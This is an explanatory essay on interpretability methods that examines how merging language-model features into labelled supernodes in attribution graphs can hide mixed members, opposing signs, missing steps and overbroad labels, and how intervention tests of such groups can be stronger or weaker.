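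Edges can also omit a feature's contribution. In the acronym prompt, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think it mainly affects where the attention layers attend, which the graph doesn't show. A feature that helps in this way would seem from the graph to have no role. They found some automatic methods insufficient, including clustering by connections in the graph.

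Matching edges are good evidence that a mixed feature works with the group, and changing the prompt gives better evidence of what they share. A researcher with neither kind of evidence is relying on the less demanding version of the criterion.

### Alternatives to inclusion

A researcher who is unsure about the mixed feature could give it its own node, labelled "synergy / Michael Jordan". This keeps its edge of 0.6 visible and shows its general meaning. But readers may think the idea of synergy helps the model answer a question about basketball. If there are dozens of such features, the diagram also becomes as hard to read as the graph it was meant to simplify.

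It may also be possible to replace the mixed unit with cleaner ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined a prompt for which the open model Gemma 3 4B translates a foreign word as "red". With one set of transcoders, the pruned graph contained only features tied to three neurons. When they used their own transcoder, the graph contained several features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". Two of these picked out a coherent part of what a polysemantic neuron responds to. They call the evidence weak. The two features were also active together, so a researcher would probably still group them. Replacing the unit also requires a better transcoder, which someone explaining a single graph may not have.

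The simplest alternative is to explicitly label the feature as ungrouped. Patel and colleagues include an "Ungrouped" category in their instructions to a language model that sorts features. They use it mainly for features that concern grammar or sentence structure, such as ones that promote "of" or "is". Researchers could also use the category for mixed features with a relevant meaning, though these would not go there automatically.

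A remainder is only an improvement if the diagram shows its edges. In the invented example, the group would contribute 2.4 and the remainder 0.6, so readers would see that a fifth of the push toward basketball comes from a feature whose place in the group is doubtful. If the researcher drops the remainder, the explanation understates the mechanism, which is the argument for including the feature. If the researcher adds the feature to the group, the total is right, but readers can't see how much of it depends on that decision.

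## What does merging features into one node hide?

Ameisen and colleagues give a formula for the arrows between supernodes, so it is possible to calculate how much an arrow depends on one doubtful feature in a supernode. Their diagrams show only the formula's result.

### How members add up to an arrow

For a source group S and a target group T, the formula is

E(S→T) = Σₜ x(t) · [Σₛ A′(s→t)] / Σₜ x(t)

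Here s is a member of S and t is a member of T. A′(s→t) is the edge from s to t after a normalisation that apparently turns it into a share of t's total input. The weight x(t), which the paper calls "frac_external", is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. For each target member, the formula adds up the normalised edges from all the source members. It then averages these sums over the target members, giving more weight to those with more outside input.

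The weighting makes sense because members of a group can get input from each other. A target member that gets nine tenths of its input from its own group is poor evidence of what drives the group from outside, so its weight is 0.1.

Suppose the source group contains feature A, which clearly belongs, and feature B, which is mixed, like the one for "synergy" and Michael Jordan. The numbers in this example are invented.

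| Source member | Edge to target 1 (outside share 1.0) | Edge to target 2 (outside share 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The merged edge is (1.0 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20) / 1.5 = 0.50 / 1.5, or about 0.33. Without B's contribution, it would be 0.40 / 1.5, or about 0.27. The mixed feature makes the arrow a quarter thicker, but the diagram shows a single arrow either way.

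A doubtful member has a different effect on the arrows that enter its group, because the formula adds over sources but averages over targets. Suppose the target group gains a third member that gets all its input from outside the group, none of it from A or B. The numerator stays at 0.50, the denominator rises to 2.5, and the arrow shrinks to 0.20. The Michael Jordan supernode is a target for the words of the prompt and a source for the basketball features. Including the "synergy" feature could therefore make the group look less dependent on the name and more important for the answer.

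Adding over sources also gives ten members with edges of 0.02 each the same arrow as one member with an edge of 0.20, so readers can't tell whether an arrow represents one strong connection or many weak ones.

### Members that oppose each other

It is unclear whether A′ keeps the signs of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues define a normalised matrix for pruning that has no signs, because they replace every edge with its absolute value. For measuring influence, they mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. But they describe the basketball features in the Michael Jordan diagram as having negative edges to "football", and a matrix without negative entries can't produce a negative arrow. They may have used a signed matrix for the supernodes or been describing the edges of individual features.

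The choice matters when members of a group have edges of opposite sign to the same target. For example, one member might have an edge of +0.30 and another −0.20 to a target that is alone in its group.

| Treatment of signs | Merged edge | A pair of members that would give the same edge |
|---|---|---|
| Keep signs | 0.10 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| Take absolute values | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Set negative edges to zero | 0.30 | 0.30 and 0 |

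If the members' effects are summed with their signs, opposing effects mostly cancel, so a group with two strong effects looks nearly irrelevant. If the absolute values are summed instead, the group looks like a strong, united influence. All three methods hide the fact that the members have opposing effects.

The acronym graph has a small real case of this. Three "Group" features have edges of −0.011, −0.005 and 0.007 to the feature for saying "DA". Their signed sum is −0.009, which shows slight suppression. Their absolute values add up to 0.023, which is more than twice as large but doesn't show the direction of the influence.

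Researchers can avoid the problem by requiring all of a group's members to have effects of the same sign, but they would have to check this for every arrow. A mixed feature might promote "basketball" like the rest of its group but oppose the group's effect on "football". Such conflicts are probably common. *ADAG* reports that features with similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions, so grouping features by what activates them can easily combine features with opposing effects.

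*Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (2025), which groups the input variables of prediction models, offers both signed and unsigned totals. Signed totals show whether variables work together or against each other, while unsigned totals show only that they matter in the same cases. A diagram could print the positive and negative totals separately, which would be +0.30 and −0.20 in the invented example.

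### Layers, positions and steps

Even before anyone groups features, a single edge in an attribution graph adds up every direct route between two features, including routes through different attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this discards a lot of interesting structure. An edge from a cross-layer feature also combines what the feature writes at several layers. An arrow between supernodes then adds these combined edges together.

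Grouping removes token positions from the diagram. A graph node is a feature at one position, so a "Michael" feature could appear as two nodes in a sentence about Michael Jordan and Michael Johnson. If a researcher puts both nodes into one "Michael" group, the diagram no longer shows which man the model's answer depends on.

Layers can matter just as much. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features influence the answer mostly through groups in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues needed these layer numbers, which boxes and arrows alone don't show, to predict the effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature over a growing range of layers. They expected the effect to level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because their method holds the layers in the range fixed and so blocks any effects passed on inside it.

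A group can also hide a step that the model needs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36+59, some features, which the researchers call lookup table features, respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They promote features for sums ending in 5. A simple argument shows why the model needs something like these lookup table features, even though they may look redundant.

Suppose a feature gets its input directly from features for the two numbers being added, so that its input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. To detect sums of 5, it must fire for both 1+4 and 2+3. But the inputs for these two additions have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the first two inputs are above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well. The feature would then also fire for a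 sum of 4 or 6, so the model can't build a general "sum is 5" feature in one step.

If a researcher merged the lookup features and the sum features into one "ends in 5" group, the diagram would show this impossible step. The mistake is easy to make. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from text examples alone, they mistook a feature for 6 plus 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could plot the feature's activity over every addition problem in their range.

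No such plot exists for most subjects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that broad ordinary-language groups, such as "unknown entity" and "harmful request", mix features at different depths that have specialised roles. The Michael Jordan supernode probably has the same problem, since it contains features for "Michael" as well as one for the full name. The diagram can't show whether the "synergy" feature helps the model recognise him or responds afterwards.

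Merging can turn a sequence into a loop. In the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", built with one transcoder per layer, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in a chain. The graph has no backward arrows, but if a researcher merges the Copenhagen features into one node and the Denmark features into another, the two nodes have arrows in both directions. Readers can't tell from the merged graph how many steps the chain has or where it starts.

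Merging repeated steps can still help, because if a graph misses one feature in a long chain, researchers may be unable to trace the path back beyond the gap. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking and list a lower risk of it as one advantage of cross-layer transcoders, which collapse many such chains into single features. Someone who only wants to know that Copenhagen leads to Denmark also hardly needs to know how many steps are in between.

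### Paths that exist only in the diagram

A more serious problem is that two arrows in a row can suggest a path that no feature carries. Suppose a "name" group feeds a middle group with two members, and the middle group feeds a basketball feature. Both members get all their input from outside their group. Compare two invented cases:

| | First member | Second member | Actual path strength | Strength in the diagram |
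|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same member does both | receives 0.40, sends 0.30 | receives 0, sends 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 |
| Different members | receives 0.40, sends 0 | receives 0, sends 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 |

"Receives" means input from the name group, and "sends" means the edge to the basketball feature. A path's strength is the product of its edges. In the first case, one member passes the name's influence on to basketball. In the second, the name has no influence on basketball through this group, because the member it activates does nothing for basketball and the member that promotes basketball gets its input from elsewhere.

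In both cases, the first merged arrow is 0.20, the average of 0.40 and 0, and the second is 0.30. A reader who multiplies them would conclude that the name promotes basketball with a strength of 0.06, which is half the true value in the first case and entirely wrong in the second.

Mixed features make this mistake more likely. The "synergy" feature could be active on the Jordan prompt partly because of the words "plays" and "sport", and still promote basketball. If it is in the Michael Jordan group, its effect on basketball seems to come from his name. Matching both the inputs and the outputs of members therefore helps keep the arrows accurate as well as the group coherent. If all members receive input from the same sources in similar proportions, the path through the group can't be false in this way.

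### How much of the answer do the diagrams explain?

The formula describes the arrows between groups in a diagram, but the diagram also omits features that researchers never put in a group. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary features.

For example, the model might not add the numbers without the features that mark a prompt as a maths problem, but these features don't help to explain why the answer is 95. A score that penalised leaving them out would favour cluttered diagrams over useful ones.

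This is a fair reason not to rely on a single score, but it means readers can't tell a diagram that omits only boring features from one that omits half the mechanism. Default pruning keeps nodes that together account for roughly 80% of the total influence on the output, so a diagram drawn from the pruned graph contains at most that much, and possibly far less.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of similar prompts and excluding features active on all of them. For sums, this would remove the "maths problem" features and keep the ones for particular digits. A researcher could then measure how much of the remaining influence the diagram covers.

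The result would depend on the family of prompts. If the prompts ask which sport various athletes play, the features for naming a sport are active throughout and count as boring, although they form one of the two main paths to "basketball". If the prompts are all questions about Michael Jordan, the features for his name would count as boring. Anyone reporting a score of this kind needs to state the family, and the score measures how well the diagram explains the differences between its prompts.

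Automated grouping can leave many features outside the groups. In 100 graphs about state capitals, the pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* put 60.2% of transcoder features into supernodes, an average of about 27 per graph, and left out about 18. When applied to neurons, the pipeline grouped only 21.6%, or about 32 out of 148, which suggests that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept.

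These counts don't show how much influence the ungrouped features have. The 18 could be mostly grammar features, or they could include some of the strongest causes of the answer.

The same experiment shows why a missing supernode is only weak evidence that the model skips a step. On "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder diagram has a supernode for Vermont, but the neuron diagram doesn't. Someone who saw only the neuron diagram might conclude that the model goes directly from Burlington to Montpelier. The transcoder diagram suggests that the model uses Vermont as an intermediate step, and that the neurons for this step were too mixed or too scattered for the pipeline to group.

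### What a diagram could report

The simplest repair is to print each member's share of each arrow. The formula makes this easy because it adds up the source members, so each one's contribution is the same expression with only that member in it:

c(s) = Σₜ x(t) · A′(s→t) / Σₜ x(t)

In the first invented example, A contributes about 0.27 and B about 0.07, which are 80% and 20% of the arrow. A label such as "0.33, including 0.07 from mixed features" would show readers how much depends on including B. If members have opposing signs, the raw contributions are clearer than percentages of the total. Edges of +0.30 and −0.20, for example, would count as 300% and −200% of the total.

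Researchers should report these shares for each arrow, because a mixed feature might account for a fifth of one arrow and most of another. A single figure for the whole group is harder to calculate, because adding up the features' separate influences on the output can count the same path twice. This happens, for example, if the "Michael" feature affects the answer only through the "Michael Jordan" feature.

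Researchers already have most of the numbers needed to show what merging hides. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) describes a pipeline that selects features with high influence, then groups them by their responses to related prompts. Such a pipeline could report the influence of the features it leaves ungrouped without further experiments. It could also list each group's layers and token positions, and the share of input that the group's members get from one another. A high share would indicate that the merged node contains several steps.

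Readers can find much of this information in the interactive graphs from Ameisen and colleagues, but few will recalculate an arrow by hand, and printing every number would make the diagram as hard to read as the original graph. The most useful number to print is probably the share of each arrow that comes from the mixed members. Whether they belong in the group hardly matters if they supply 2% of an arrow, but if they supply 60%, most of the effect that the diagram attributes to Michael Jordan comes from features that may not belong in his group.

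## How can a group's label claim too much?

If a diagram printed each member's share of an arrow, readers could see how much of the arrow comes from mixed features, but the box would still be called "Michael Jordan". Readers can infer more from this name than the evidence supports. They may think that every member is about Michael Jordan, although one responds more strongly to "synergy". They may also expect the group to do the same job on other prompts, or assume that it contains everything the model does with his name on this prompt.

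Each of these mistakes can occur without the others. A group could contain only features that respond only to Michael Jordan and still supply just a tenth of the push toward "basketball", while a group full of features that also respond to unrelated things could supply nearly all of it.

### Labels that misdescribe the members

The clearest evidence about labels comes from arithmetic, where researchers can check a label against all 10,000 additions in their range. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from text examples alone. For example, they first took a feature for 6 plus 9 to represent any sum ending in 5.

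They misread this feature because they relied on what came after it in the examples. When one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum always ends in 5, so every example fitted the wrong label. The mistake shows only in additions such as 7+8, where the sum ends in 5 but the feature stays off. A list of texts that activate the feature can't include such a case. Checking the feature's outputs wouldn't have helped either, because it directly promotes numbers ending in 5.

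The wrong label was also too broad. Of the 10,000 additions, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, but only 200 combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. Anyone who trusted the label would expect the feature to be active on at least five times as many additions as it really is.

Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling features for approximate sums apart by scale. For some other features, they couldn't tell whether the feature responded to only a few numbers or those numbers were just common in their sample. They expect labels to be worse in subjects where nobody can plot every input, such as the many shades of refusal. Even the corrected label is known to be right only for additions in the format they tested.

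The problem also appears with ordinary words. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined publicly available sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Each of the model's 32 layers has its own autoencoder with 32,768 features. Another language model, o4-mini, had labeled the features.

One feature in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee". When the researchers gave the model a short text about coffee shops and coffins, the feature was active on "coff" in both words. They then steered against the feature on a prompt about five people at a funeral that ended with "lowered the". The model continued with "coffin" without steering and with "casket" at a steering coefficient of −20. The feature therefore seems to track a string of letters, and suppressing it made the model avoid a word unrelated to coffee.

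They found other labels that were wrong in different ways:

- A feature with a label about Morocco also responds to "morsel" and "morals". Amplifying it made the model write "Morocco" on one prompt and "morning" on another.
- A feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responds to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own.
- A feature whose label mentions climate change is active on 96.67% of all tokens.

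They also compared five features in layer 18 whose labels are all about coffee. For each feature, they chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label, then measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. If the labels captured the differences between the features, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own list, relative to the others. This happened for only two of the five lists.

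Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show that failures are easy to find, and say that the examples are not representative, so the study can't be used to estimate how common bad labels are. The "casket" result comes from a single sampled continuation. The labels were also automatic, and Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable. Still, automatic labels can sometimes describe a mixture, as with a feature in layer 1 of the same model labeled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins".

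A feature for "coff" could still be a reasonable member of a group. If the prompt asked for a word that starts like "coffee", the shared letters would be the relevant facet, as the letter D is for "Digital". On a prompt about hot drinks, the feature might help produce the answer because it is active on "coffee". But a reader who saw only the label "coffee" would not expect the feature to also be active on "coffin" in a text about funerals.

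### Why a plausible label is weak evidence

A label usually starts with a handful of texts that activate a feature strongly. Research on an older language model shows that what these texts have in common can be an unreliable guide to what the feature represents.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the final layer of Google's BERT model. They ran sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten from each dataset that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates. Those from a collection of novels described people handling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone with only one of these datasets would have had a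 convincing label for the neuron, without seeing that it didn't fit the top sentences from the others.

The researchers then checked how often people see such patterns. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random sample or a list of top sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
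| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A random direction is an arbitrary combination of neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to represent a concept. Yet random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Finding a pattern in a neuron's sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the neuron represents that pattern. It is still good evidence that the sentences resemble each other, since random sentences rarely produce a pattern.

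Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. Within one region, the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they look alike. In another region, the sentences furthest along the same direction form a different cluster. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

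The annotators contributed as well. One reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns in 25.

Some directions do have a consistent meaning, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find it. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words, this held in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. The study examined neurons and whole sentences, so its percentages may not apply to sparse features that are active on particular tokens.

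*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) defends its method in response to the study. It examines neurons that predict one specific next token, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general. Its text comes from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples draws on at least two of them. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

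Ameisen and colleagues have some of the same protection, because they drew their examples from several public datasets, including chat logs, and also show texts that activate a feature more weakly. Weaker examples are particularly useful for finding a second meaning. Without them, it would be easy to misjudge a feature that fires more on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". But these varied examples didn't prevent the mistake about 6 plus 9, because every text that activated the feature fitted both labels.

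One remedy is to test labels automatically. Usually, a language model describes a feature based on some texts, then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher interpretability score.

However, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) found that such scores are similar for trained transformers and for randomly initialised ones, whose weights still have their random starting values. A random transformer hasn't learned anything about coffee or basketball. If its features score about as well, a high score can't show that a feature corresponds to something the model learned.

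Even a random network carries information about which words are in its input, so one of its features could respond consistently to "coffee". The description "responds to coffee" would then be accurate and earn a high score, but it wouldn't show that the network has learned what coffee is or uses the feature to answer questions.

The scores can still be useful for comparing ways of describing the same trained model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their features scored better as they made their transcoders larger, and that transcoder features scored well above neurons. The result from Heap and colleagues means that a good score alone is weak support for a label, but it doesn't undermine such comparisons. The result also concerns single features, and a group of accurately labeled features can still have a misleading name.

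### The same label on other prompts

Readers who see a label such as "Michael Jordan" on one diagram will probably expect the same features to be active whenever the model reads about him.

Ameisen and colleagues tested a similar expectation for features that make the model say a particular word. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. The features were also less general in larger transcoders, which is what feature splitting would produce.

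Each feature may have a clear meaning, such as making the model more likely to output "during" in one kind of sentence, but the group of features for that word can change from prompt to prompt. Suppose one prompt activates features A, B and C, a second activates C, D and E, and a third activates E, F and G. A researcher could accurately label all three groups "say 'during'". Yet the first and third groups share no features, so switching off A, B and C would do nothing on the third prompt.

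The test used only one word and twelve prompts. Ameisen and colleagues don't report how many of the prompts the most general feature covered, and a feature active on eleven of them would be close to what they were looking for. A researcher could pool the features from all twelve prompts into one group, which might work as a general unit. The result counts against assuming that a group from a single prompt is already such a unit.

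Features with the same label can behave differently. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features in Llama 3.1 8B whose labels mention coffee. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, are all labelled "references to coffee", but they respond to different parts of the same text and change the model's output in different ways.

Some groups carry over to another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from a prompt about the state containing Oakland and activated them on the Dallas prompt, while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the California group has the same role on both prompts, although the prompts differ by only one word.

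A mixed feature can also be active where the label doesn't apply. Suppose the four members of the Michael Jordan group have activations of 5, 3, 1 and 2 on the Jordan prompt, and the fourth is a mixed feature that reaches 8 on a text about synergy. Someone who used the group's total activation to detect mentions of Jordan would get 11 on the prompt and at least 8 on the synergy text, even if that text never mentions him. The mixed feature may help explain the answer on the Jordan prompt, but it makes the group a poor detector across many texts.

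### How much of the answer a label covers

Readers may also assume that a group labeled "Michael Jordan" covers the model's whole use of his name, but it contains only the features that the researchers found and chose. Suppose a basketball feature gets an input of 5.0 from the token "Jordan", with 3.0 coming from the group, 0.8 from ungrouped features and 1.2 from error nodes. An arrow showing 3.0 from the group is correct, but the label doesn't indicate that this is only 60% of the input from that token.

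Ameisen and colleagues published a pruned graph for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The graph's replacement score is 0.61, so about two fifths of the influence on the output can't be traced back to the prompt through features. A diagram with only some of the graph's features would explain even less. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

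Coverage is uneven across the groups in the acronym prompt. The group for saying D first has six features and the group for saying A second has only one, though the diagram makes them look like equal parts of one mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of the single A feature, the answer hardly changed, and they had to steer five times as strongly to see an effect. They attribute this partly to the group's small size and partly to the group acting indirectly, through the features for saying "DA".

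A small effect therefore doesn't prove that most of the mechanism is missing. But readers can't tell from the two similar names that one group affects the answer much less than the other at the same setting.

A group's name also describes each member less fully than it seems to. Ameisen and colleagues say that their interpretations of features are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when and how strongly the features activate. A feature's edges are proportional to its activation, so if two basketball features have the same outgoing weights but activations of 2 and 6, the second has three times the effect of the first. The word "basketball" describes both equally well, so it identifies the kind of influence they have but not the amount.

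### How far does the defence go?

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are shorthand and their diagrams are simplified and subjective, and readers can check both in the interactive graphs. They also describe the case studies as existence proofs, which are evidence that a mechanism operates in one case but don't guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

The method doesn't use labels to calculate the edges, so renaming the "Michael Jordan" group "Group 7" would leave every number in the graph the same. Ameisen and colleagues find that even imperfect labels let them see significant structure. However, readers remember the explanation that the model recognises Michael Jordan and therefore says "basketball", and that explanation depends on the labels being right.

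This defence works well for the "synergy" feature. Ameisen and colleagues mention it in the text and link to its examples, so readers of that passage shouldn't think that all members are purely about Michael Jordan. The defence works less well for mistakes that the researchers haven't noticed, because a reader who checks a label in the interactive graph sees mainly the same kind of evidence that led to the mistake about 6 plus 9. Some errors are still easy to spot in the graph, such as when a feature's examples include both coffee and coffins.

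The objection that a label claims too much about other prompts hardly applies to the two papers, because they say that each graph describes one prompt. The risk is that other people will reuse the name without this restriction. Ameisen and colleagues published graphs for the Michael Jordan prompt and a French version, "Fait: Michael Jordan joue au", so anyone can check whether the "synergy" feature appears in both.

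The defence is weakest on how much of the answer a group explains. A warning that diagrams capture a small fraction of the model applies equally to every diagram, so it doesn't help readers tell a group that accounts for most of an effect from one that accounts for very little. The full graph contains many of the numbers needed to find out, but readers have to do the calculation. Changing the label to "active on 'Michael Jordan', includes mixed features" would correct the impression about the group's members, but researchers would have to measure and print the group's share to show how much of the answer it explains.

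## Do interventions show that the members belong together?

To look for evidence that the original model uses a group's members together, researchers intervene on all of them at once. The edges of an attribution graph can't show this because they describe the replacement model, and the labels can't because they come from people's judgement.

### How researchers test a supernode

Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply the activation of every member of a supernode by −1, so an activation of 5 becomes −5. They then record the total activation of each of the other supernodes, as a fraction of its original value, and the probabilities of the output tokens. If the diagram is right, supernodes further along the same path should weaken and those on other paths should mostly stay the same.

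A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers have to choose a range of layers in which to change it. Inside the range, they hold the MLP outputs at their original values plus the intended change. After the last layer in the range, the model runs normally, but with its attention patterns frozen. They call this constrained patching. A simpler method would add the feature's output at each layer during an ordinary run, but this could count the same influence twice, because adding the output at layer 2 may already produce part of the output that the transcoder assigns to the feature at layer 3.

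On the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the Michael Jordan group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the output "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features, which lie between his name and the answer, also had a large effect on the output. These results match the two parallel paths in the diagram.

The tests on 36+59 gave more specific results. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

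Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppression, because many interventions can make a model lose the right answer, including damage that has nothing to do with Texas, but few can make it give the capital of one particular other state.

### Why these tests are easy to pass

Some of the effects are almost guaranteed. With attention frozen, the weights behind the edges can't change. So if the edge from the Michael Jordan features to a basketball feature is 3.0, reversing their activations changes it to −3.0, and the basketball feature's input falls by 6.0. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method nearly forces such direct effects, and guarantees them if the range ends at the layer where the later feature reads its input.

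The informative part of the test is the effect on the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Michael Jordan group, the basketball features had to weaken, but later layers could have compensated and kept the answer the same.

The researchers also chose the last layer of the range separately for each group, taking the one that reduced the correct output most. They varied it because no single range captures the whole effect. A short range leaves out some of what the features write, while a long range blocks the knock-on effects inside it. But picking the largest of several results makes a group look more important than a typical result would, and the same choice would make an irrelevant group look more important too.

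They also chose the strength of the interventions by trial and error. Setting a group's activations to zero is the natural way to test what the model would do without it, but this often didn't change the answer, so they used negative multiples of the activations. When they added features that weren't active on a prompt, they often used activations well above the features' usual ones. They suspect this is necessary because their interventions capture only part of the mechanism. It could also mean that some groups matter less than they appear to in the diagrams, and a test that raises the strength until the output changes can't distinguish the two explanations.

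Steering a larger group at the same strength has a larger effect, which partly explains why the one-member group for saying A second needed stronger steering than the six-member group for saying D first. This matters for disputed members because adding features that push in the same direction can make a group more likely to pass, whether or not the label describes those features.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups before testing them, but this safeguard doesn't cover the choice of layers and strengths, or show how often another group of the same size would have passed. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse because they usually change several features at once and check only the direction of the effects.

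### Grouping features with probe prompts

A fairer test would compare a group with other features that have the same chance of affecting the output. Birardi and Paulo (2026) made this comparison in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, and replaced manual grouping with fixed rules so that they could test thousands of groups.

The pipeline starts with an attribution graph from the small open model Gemma-2-2B for a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". It keeps the features that together account for 95% of the influence, typically 200 to 700 of them. A language model then picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The probes have a similar structure to the original prompt but different content.

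The pipeline runs every feature on every probe and summarises each feature's responses in a few numbers, which the researchers call a Cross-Prompt Activation Signature. The signature records whether the feature peaks on the same word each time, how many different words it peaks on, how concentrated its activity is, and whether the peaks fall on content words, such as "Texas", or function words, such as "is".

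The signature and the feature's layer determine which of four roles the feature gets:

| Role | Typical behaviour on the probes | Example of a group name |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Peaks on the same content word each time | Texas |
| Semantic concept | Peaks on several related content words | Hopper |
| Relationship | Active across much of the prompt, without a clear peak | (capital) related |
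| Say X | In layer 7 or later, peaks on function words near the word it promotes | Say (Austin) |

The pipeline groups features with the same role and name into a supernode and leaves out features whose role or name changes too much between probes. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few pilot graphs and froze them before the main experiments, so they could not tune the groups to the final results.

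The names can still be too specific. One feature in layer 4 responds most strongly to "Hopper", so the naming rule would call it a feature for the painter Edward Hopper. But it also responds to "paintings", "artworks" and "painter" in a probe that doesn't mention him.

### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to make the model give the answer to a different question. For example, they took a prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, suppressed the groups for Indiana and Indianapolis, and amplified the groups for Minnesota and Saint Paul. The model's prediction changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St. Paul".

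The experiments consisted of 44,596 interventions across four domains. The prompts asked for the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of the artist who made a painting.

By default, they multiplied the features to suppress by −2 and the features to amplify by 20, and added the results to the residual stream in later layers. This seems to be the simpler method that can count an influence twice, so their intervention strengths aren't comparable with those in Ameisen and colleagues' tests. But they left attention free to change, so the method guarantees much less of the outcome.

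They compared the labelled groups with two controls. The first, a matched random control, was a set of features drawn at random from outside all the groups related to the domain's concepts, with the same number of features and spread over layers as the labelled group. They drew three such sets for each swap. For the second control, they selected features in order of influence in the graph, starting with the most influential and ignoring labels, until the total influence matched that of the labelled features.

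The table shows how often the new answer appeared in the model's continuation.

| Domain | Swaps | Labelled groups | Matched random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did better in every domain, by a very large margin for states and books. Their advantage is much less certain for paintings, where the influence-matched control covers only 56 of the 90 swaps. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% of those 56, and the difference from the control could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The control for products also seems to cover only 90 of the 132 swaps, since its 1.1% success rate corresponds to one success in 90.

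The scoring is lenient. If the first piece of text the model produces is "Mark", it counts as a hit for "Mark Zuckerberg". The same rule applies to the controls, so it can't explain the gaps, but the absolute success rates would probably be lower under a stricter rule.

### How much comes from choosing the best settings?

The success rates for the labelled groups are the best of several attempts. Each domain has three fields, such as city, state and capital, and Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of them for each swap. If a swap failed at a strength of 20, they tried strengths from 0.1 upwards until one worked. If none worked, they tried six more near the point where the output began to change sharply. They searched for the best strength in the controls too, but they had only three sets to choose from in the random control and one in the influence-matched control.

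With all three fields and a fixed strength of 20, the labelled groups succeeded on 31.4% of swaps for states, 6.7% for books, 23.5% for products and 4.4% for paintings. Single random sets at the same strength succeeded on 4.6% for states and at most 0.5% for the other three. The labelled groups still did better in all four cases, but their success rate for books is less than a tenth of the rate in the table.

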